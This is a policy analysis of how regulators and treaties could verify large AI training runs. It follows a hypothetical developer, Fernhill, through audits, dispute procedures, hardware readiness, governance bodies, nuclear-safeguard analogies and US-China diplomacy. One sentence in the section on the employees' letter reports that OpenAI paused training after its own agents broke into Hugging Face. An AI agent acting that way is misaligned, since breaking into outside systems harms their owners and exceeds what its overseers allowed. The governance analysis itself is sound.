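A system with several layers can still be weak at one task, and Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If the regulator has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false description of a declared run, 80 per cent of finding undeclared work on registered chips and 30 per cent of finding a hidden site, the system has only about a 30 per cent chance of catching such a cheat. Adding another check on the declared run wouldn't raise that chance.

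Small violations can also add up. Two undeclared pieces of work of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, one at a registered site and one elsewhere, would together exceed 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each task at half the overall limit.

### Handling an ambiguous finding

On 7 June, the auditors find that one row of Fernhill's racks drew full power on three nights when its chips were supposedly idle. The cause might be a hidden run, technicians testing repaired chips, or a meter set to the wrong time.

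In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya explains why such cases endanger an agreement. A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. Checks deter less if a cheat can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every bug as deliberate. Cankaya recommends finding out in advance which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of increasingly deep disclosures that always ends by attributing the problem to error or malice.

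For Fernhill, the process could take 30 days:

1. Fernhill has five days to explain the readings and supply evidence, such as repair tickets from those nights.
2. If the explanation is inadequate, the auditors get deeper access for two weeks. They read every job record for that row, interview the technicians and test more of the chips.
3. Day 21 is the deadline for evidence. Anything Fernhill produces later can support an appeal but can't delay the ruling.
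4. By day 30, a panel that took no part in approving the run decides whether the cause was an error, a breach or still unknown. It puts its reasons in the log.
5. If there was a breach, the regulator applies a penalty from a published scale, which could range from a fine to refusing permission to use M-5.

The second step resembles nuclear inspections. When the International Atomic Energy Agency gets certain ambiguous results, it has a facility's entire stock of nuclear material measured again, which is slow and expensive. At Fernhill, the equivalent would be a count of all 100,000 chips. The cost gives an honest company a reason to keep good records.

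Evidence will sometimes be gone, so Cankaya's requirement that the process always end in a clear attribution seems too optimistic, and the panel needs a rule for unknown causes. If Fernhill failed to keep the required records or refused access, that should count as a breach in itself. In other unexplained cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, so that nobody can commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. The panel should consider a company's whole history, because if it saw a 30 per cent chance that each of five unrelated incidents was deliberate, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one was (1 − 0.7^5).

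In an emergency, the regulator could order Fernhill to switch off its chips during the investigation. Shutting down the whole site for a week would lose 16.8 million accelerator-hours, worth about $34 million at $2 an hour. The regulator should shut down only the suspicious row unless it has evidence of a wider problem.

Even strong evidence won't help if officials explain it away. An official who approved the run has a reason to accept a weak excuse, and a government may not want to halt a company its economy depends on. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which AI Futures Project recommends how governments could delay superintelligence, includes similar failures in its appendix. The monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or decision-makers underestimate risks because they want to succeed. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and escalate on ambiguous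 evidence. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against this.

The procedure can limit both mistakes. The regulator should decide what counts as a breach before it sees the results. If the panel misses its deadline, M-5 should stay out of use, so that delay doesn't favour the company. The log will also record who dismissed an alarm and why. This may make officials more careful, but they could still fail to act.

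Rival states would have no such panel unless they created one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes between governments short of destroying each other's computing power. The review contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the warning about AI might be a judgement by experts who often disagree.

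One of Plan A's authors replied that research transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but this arrangement leaves nobody to make the ruling in step 4. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions in arms control, where experts from each side try to resolve ambiguities before they become crises. Any treaty on AI should have such a commission from the start.

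### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. Several appear in more than one row below because their simple versions are much closer to being ready for use than their secure versions.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; classifying workloads when the owner cooperates; coarse power monitoring; trade data on chips; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting runs above a threshold |
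| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Classifying workloads when the owner tries to evade; identity checks on cloud customers; software that locates chips; chip registries; commercial attestation; outside limits on cluster size; full controls on the chipmaking supply chain |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Meters on chips; attestation of AI workloads; proof of training; a separate "guarantee processor" that records a chip's work; attestation that can withstand a hostile state; off-switches; remote disablement; chips that enforce licences |
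| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Several parties jointly controlling the start of a run; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

Most of the mechanisms in the first row help a regulator monitor cooperative companies. The mechanisms that rival states would need most are largely in the third row. Ansari estimates that these will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If work had begun when the ratings appeared, the mechanisms would be widespread between October 2031 and April 2034. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because the mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

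Even the earliest of those dates may be too late. In AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the US and Chinese governments acted decisively.

Research since April changes some of the ratings. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have since measured this in simulations, but not in an operating data centre. FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving which model produced a reply, is a working prototype for a large model, but it does little to advance proof of training.

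The most important change is progress on devices that technicians could add to existing data centres. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose network taps on every cable into or out of a computing cluster. The taps would hash the data passing through, so that auditors could later demand any of it and check it against the hashes.

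Cankaya's working draft describes a complete system built around such taps, using parts already on the market. Each side would make or choose its own checking equipment, and several devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes, so that no single manufacturer could defeat the system. The draft calls for installation within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. If Fernhill's 100,000 accelerators cost $30,000 each, 1 per cent would be $30 million, or $300 per accelerator.

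Those are design goals, and progress towards them is uneven. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that workshop participants mostly agreed on a first product, in which a developer declares its workloads and added devices check them. But Amodo Design, a company building prototypes, reviewed the 17 engineering areas that the network-tap approach needs and found only four active. Six had not started and seven were not on track, according to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

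### What to build in which order

Within months, a domestic regulator could have the request form, two logs with witnesses, a registry of the largest developers' chips, and approvals that need several signatures. It could also require basic compute reports, read meters at the gate, trace payments, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider the methods that rely on people unusually quick to set up, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. Together, these measures would probably expose careless reporting and many large discrepancies, but a company willing to falsify its records might still escape detection.

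Record-keeping rules should come first, because nobody can recreate a checkpoint or job log that a company deleted in 2027. A registry of chip sales should also start early, because each year without one adds more chips that someone will have to trace later.

Within a few years, auditors could have repeatable training software, a trusted cluster for reruns, and network taps and sensors in every row of racks. They could also have enough inspectors to search for hidden sites, and have run enough staged violations to know how often their checks fail together. A regulator could then reasonably expect to catch a large breach at a known site even if the owner tried to hide it. Baker and colleagues think determined cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

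Some parts still need research, including meters and licences that the chip's owner can't defeat, secure attestation across thousands of chips, and proof of training that resists forged histories and covers reinforcement learning. Governments should fund this work now because its results will take years to reach most data centres, but a domestic approval system can start without them.

### Whether to start with data centres that don't train

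Researchers disagree about where to focus most of their effort over the next few years. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives priority to "inference-only" data centres, which may run existing models but not train new ones. It lists equipment for converting existing sites among the most important verification projects for further work and says that parts of this work are under way. In its scenario, developers resume building more capable models in January 2030, once the participating countries are confident that they can prevent theft of the models.

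This is a good place to begin because an auditor can repeat or prove a single reply with little computation, while checking a whole training run takes far more. Technicians could add the equipment to existing sites, and customers could keep using AI while training stopped. The checks might be useful even if they missed a little research. AI Futures Project estimates that cutting the compute for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times, so progress that would otherwise take two months would take about a year.

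*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is much less confident about the current designs. Based on about a week of research, it concludes that existing prototypes would probably be ineffective because they try to slow training by restricting communication between servers, and reinforcement learning needs relatively little of it. However, it finds that stronger measures could probably gain at least a year if governments started preparing early.

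Ansari raises a related problem. Models now do more computation when they answer questions, and training and inference may look increasingly alike. A rule that permits one and forbids the other could then become hard to apply.

Detection might also be too slow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if inspectors took several days to detect a violation, an intelligence explosion might already be over. The "dry tinder" is the large stock of chips that Plan A would let countries build and use for other purposes. If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly switch them to research. Inference-only checks might work perfectly until the collapse and still leave more chips available for a race. AI Futures Project acknowledges the criticism and suggests exploring a version that limits the number of chips instead.

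Lui warns against pursuing inference checks alone, which seems right for an approval system. With only those checks, Fernhill's regulator would have to either forbid large training runs or trust Fernhill's account of what happened in them.

Much of the equipment would serve both purposes. The taps and trusted cluster in Cankaya's design could check declared training as well as inference, and both checks need the same registry and log. Engineers could test the equipment first on the chips that serve Fernhill's customers, where each check is small and a mistake does little harm. Work on repeatable training and forged histories should proceed at the same time, because a regulator will need the results as soon as it approves its first large run.

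## Who should run the system, and who would accept it

Someone has to keep Fernhill's registry entries, run the log, sign the approval, appoint the auditors and hear any appeal. A national regulator, an industry body or an international agency could take charge of all five jobs, but each has different powers and different reasons to be lenient with Fernhill.

| Job | National regulator | Industry body | International agency |
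|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the registry | Three public agencies, each with part of the record | A trustee that keeps members' entries from each other | Each state, which gives the agency commitments and opens entries on request |
| Run the log | Two outside operators, with independent witnesses | Two outside operators, with insurers and customers among the witnesses | Each state, with its rivals among the witnesses |
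| Sign approvals | Three of five agencies | A panel with no current employees of members | National regulators, within limits set by treaty |
| Appoint auditors | A separate audit office | The trustee | The agency, although a state could reject individual inspectors |
| Hear appeals | A tribunal, then the courts | An arbitrator named in the members' contract | A standing commission of experts from several states |

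Only the national regulator can fine Fernhill or get a warrant to enter its building. But the regulator's powers end at the border, so it can't inspect a data centre that Fernhill rents abroad. It may also hesitate to stop a company that its government regards as a national asset.

An industry body could draw on the companies' own engineers, and the nuclear industry offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants. Its ratings affect what members pay for insurance, but a government commission still issues the licences. AI companies likewise share an interest in preventing a disaster at any one of them. However, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave the body, and competitors that jointly decided when each could train a model might break antitrust law.

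The White House accord also relies on companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An industry body seems better suited to writing technical standards and sharing test equipment than to approving runs.

An international agency could check rival states, which neither of the other candidates can do. It would have only the powers states gave it, and states could take years to agree on them.

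Whoever runs the system, some of the five jobs should be kept separate. An official who signed approvals and also controlled the log and its witnesses could backdate an approval. One who signed approvals and chose the auditors could pick a lenient team to avoid an embarrassing finding. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two roles in 1974 because they conflicted.

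Separation also has a drawback, since each of the five bodies can blame the others for a delay. The log and the appeals body need the most independence, because they are the main protection against a dishonest regulator. The audit office could share staff and computers with the registry, since auditors will consult the registry constantly.

### What nuclear safeguards offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking declarations about a dangerous technology with peaceful uses. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and where they hold it. Each site keeps accounts of what arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. The quarterly balance of Fernhill's chips would work in much the same way.

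Measurement error limits what plutonium accounts can show. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, could disappear without a clear discrepancy.

The accounts also cover only what the state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were regularly visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to address this. States that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining, fuel research and making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared material.

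An AI agency should have this wider access from the start. For Fernhill, the agency would be able to check chip makers' sales records and electricity data, and to visit, at short notice, buildings that aren't in the registry.

The comparison works much less well for AI models. A plant has 8 kilograms less plutonium after someone steals that amount, but if someone copies M-5's weights, Fernhill still has M-5 and every account still balances. An agency can therefore keep accounts of chips, but it can't use those records to track or recover copies of a finished model. This makes checks before and during training more important.

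Chips also have many lawful uses, unlike highly enriched uranium, which has so few civilian uses that an undeclared stock is alarming in itself. A hall of 50,000 accelerators could be used to answer customers' questions, model the climate or train a forbidden model, and its operator could switch between these on the same day. Once the chips' memory has been cleared, no physical test will show what they computed.

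AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a bomb in a few weeks. Fernhill could pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in less than six days.

An AI agency would have to inspect mainly the United States and China, which would be the politically hardest part of its work. The IAEA has never had to do this, because its compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China admit inspectors only to civilian sites they have offered.

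### Transparency and security

A check that proves compliance can also reveal information an enemy could use. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The trade-off is most severe when the information is very sensitive and the check reveals more than is needed to prove compliance. It disappears if the other side's spies already know everything the check would reveal.

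Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to collect trade secrets from civilian biotechnology companies.

States accept weaker verification when they think cheating would do them little harm. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, but they spent decades working on verification before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because AI might provide so much military and economic power, a treaty limiting it would probably need checks at least as strong as those for chemical weapons.

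Letting software examine the secrets and report only whether they comply could reduce the trade-off. The Oxford report also considers human assessors, who can notice problems that a fixed test would miss, but whose memories can't be wiped like a computer's. Assessors might therefore report only "complies" or "does not comply" for each judgement, then accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. At the extreme, they might live and work for years at an isolated site. The report considers this unworkable in most cases but keeps it as a last resort for disputes that could end an important agreement.

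The Oxford report suggests putting the checking computers in a data centre in a neutral country, where nothing enters or leaves without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the building. Governments could start building such a data centre now, but no publicly known method would reliably protect it against the most capable attackers. The report treats this as a major open question for AI verification.

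A larger neutral site could also make an agreement harder to abandon. If two states moved some of their ordinary AI chips there in step, a state that left the agreement would risk losing those chips. Chip licences could have a similar effect if a state's rival holds the licensing keys, because the rival might lock the state's chips if it left. A state that holds its own keys can leave and keep using its hardware.

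States also have to choose between direct and indirect verification. In direct verification, the international agency would inspect Fernhill itself. In indirect verification, it would check whether the American regulator had put the agreed standards into law and was enforcing them, much as international bodies assess countries' oversight of aviation. The inspected state usually prefers indirect checks because they let it keep its secrets from foreigners, but direct checks give the other side better evidence.

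Indirect checks are probably enough between allies with independent regulators. A treaty between the United States and China would need at least some direct inspection of large data centres, because indirect checks would require each government to trust the other's officials to report a breach by a company from their own country.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft of such a treaty. Its four authors work at MIRI and believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. They want to postpone building it until it can be made safe, potentially for decades.

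The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, and both countries could also verify compliance independently. The rules for a training run would depend on its total compute.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on Fernhill's 50,000 accelerators | Cost at $2 per accelerator-hour |
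|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 8 minutes | Up to $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 8 minutes to 14 hours | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 14 hours | More than $1.4 million |

Fernhill's run would be 100 times over the limit. Developers also used more than 10^24 FLOP to train two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

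To enforce this, governments would first have to find the chips. Companies would report the chips they own, and police and intelligence agencies would check those reports against supply-chain records, power use and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. Owners would move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards.

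MIRI would leave 16-chip clusters unregistered. At Fernhill's speed per chip, such a cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the exemption is compatible with the ban on runs that large. But it would need only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the rule requiring approval for smaller runs would depend heavily on developers' honesty.

The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would provide much of the evidence. The research ban looks harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few people can develop a better training method with little equipment.

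Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Verification could leak sensitive information. The agreement could also create openings for authoritarian rule, although they think this risk is lower than on the present course. They also acknowledge that the plan does not yet have political support and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

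Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, the figure Scher and colleagues use, might accept almost any of them, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent would probably prefer a system that lets Fernhill's run go ahead under supervision. That system would need much the same registry and chip monitoring as a ban, so disagreement about the ban is no reason to delay building them.

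### The employees' letter

IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not ask for one immediately. According to the text quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

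A simple calculation shows why verification could change this. Let two companies each gain 3 points a month if both wait. If one secretly races while the other waits, it gains 5. If both race, each gains 1. Over 24 months, two honest companies earn 72 points each. A company that cheats for d months before its rival finds out, after which both race, earns

5d + (24 − d) = 24 + 4d

This is more than 72 only if d is greater than 12, so a check that exposes cheating within a year makes honesty the better choice. But if three months of secret development were enough to win outright, a check that took four months would be useless. The deadline for detection therefore depends on how quickly a cheater could gain a decisive lead.

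Some company leaders are sympathetic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI had just paused training after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. IFP considers pacing a vague idea that could cover many policies, but it supports developing verification now.

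### The unpublished American framework

The Trump administration finished its framework for reviewing advanced models by 1 August, as the June executive order required. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, urged President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could strengthen those companies' position and help them capture the regulator. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules. In early November the administration was still refusing to release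 information about it, according to The Information.

The critics have the better case. Test questions on biological weapons need to stay secret, but the list of models that need review, the deadlines and the grounds for refusal can be published without that risk. If those rules are secret, Fernhill can't plan to comply with them, and a court can't tell whether officials applied them fairly.

### Britain, the United States and China

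Britain wants international standards for AI, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, and developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

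The guardrail on independent checks could lead to audits like Fernhill's, but the announcement does not mention a registry, approvals or a body to run them. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects the global rules Burnham is seeking. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

The American and Chinese governments are talking, but mostly about warnings and testing. At a White House summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical and don't mention verification. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*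 that it is unclear which incidents would require a warning or what information each side would give.

Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), but supporting talks is much easier than consenting to inspections.

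At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. The agreement would also be very hard to check. According to the Oxford report, states could verify detailed rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent even after five years of serious effort, though the prospects for data centres are much better.

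The talks also need people who can act on them. When the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings wants to avoid this mismatch next time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models and set thresholds.

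### Objections and replies

Companies worry that verification will expose their trade secrets. But if software reruns 300 segments of Fernhill's training and reports only whether each one passes, the auditors receive just 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. A malicious test could still leak secrets by making its pass or fail results depend on them, so Fernhill's engineers would need to read the test's code before it runs. The greater danger is that someone breaks into the trusted cluster while it holds Fernhill's real files.

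Poorer countries could object that the United States and China would write the rules and keep their advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, since it recognises five nuclear powers and forbids everyone else to become one. Other states accepted this partly in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. MIRI's draft likewise suggests offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. The offer would be more credible if those members also had seats on the appeals commission and could host the neutral data centre, because the United States and China could not then withdraw it at will.

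Verification could also favour large companies. Fernhill's audit adds 0.7 per cent to the cost of its run, but the same audit would add 7 per cent to the cost of a run with a tenth of the compute (10^25 FLOP). Charging by the accelerator-hour, with smaller audits and shorter forms for smaller runs, would remove most of that difference. Large companies would still have more lawyers and better contacts in government, which is another reason to publish the rules.

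The danger of state control is harder to address. A government that can refuse permission to train a model can punish a company for its politics, or demand favours in exchange for approval. This power does not depend on a new approval system. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without any formal test. Published criteria, several signatories, a log of refusals and an independent appeal would make abuse harder to hide, but would give little protection if one party controlled every agency and the courts. Chips that stop working without a government licence would make the problem much worse, because officials could shut down a company without going to court.

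Opponents also warn that an approval system would make a country lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Fernhill waited six weeks for its approval, almost a quarter of that time. The delay would matter less if Fernhill applied while it was still preparing its data and testing its code. However, the United States would be unwise to begin a long pause without good evidence that China was doing the same.

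Finally, a state could sign an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, so this case is weak evidence about agreements with strong checks, but it shows that a signature alone is almost no evidence of compliance. States should agree to a limit only if they could detect violations in time to respond. Today that might mean limiting very large training runs at known sites, while a ban on small experiments would be nearly impossible to enforce.

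### What each party would need

None of the main parties has published a full list of its conditions, but its interests suggest some likely ones.

| Party | What could persuade it | What it would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | The same rules for every competitor from the same date, and protection from antitrust claims | Letting inspectors remove code or weights |
| Smaller developers | Published rules, and fees in proportion to compute | A fixed charge for every audit |
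| US government | Good evidence that China is keeping to the same limits | Foreign control over American chips |
| Chinese government | An equal role, equipment its own experts can examine, and perhaps fewer export controls on chips | Chips that depend on keys held in America |
| Other governments | Access to AI, and a vote on changes to the rules | Limits that the two leading powers can rewrite alone |

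The two governments' conditions partly conflict. American officials value the chip controls because the controls preserve their country's lead, while China might want them relaxed in return for accepting inspections. Brookings lists how the controls relate to the dialogue among the issues that negotiators still have to settle. One possible bargain would let China buy more chips if inspectors could count them and monitor their use, but the United States would first need confidence that the monitoring works.

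Much of the preparation needs no treaty. A national regulator can start a registry, a log and audits under domestic law. IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry, led partly by the Commerce Department's CAISI, to develop verification equipment. The consortium would open test sites to companies and nonprofits and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and it wants countries with AI institutes to build their technical skills together. These projects would be useful even if no government agreed to slow down, because they would also help companies protect their models and prove claims to customers.

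Governments can also make later inspections less intrusive by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, as the Oxford report suggests. This is much cheaper to do before construction than after.

The United States and China could even begin an escrow like the one Philippe and colleagues proposed for North Korea. Each could send the other a cryptographic commitment to a list of its large data centres through the new incident channel, and reveal the list only if the two later agreed to inspections.
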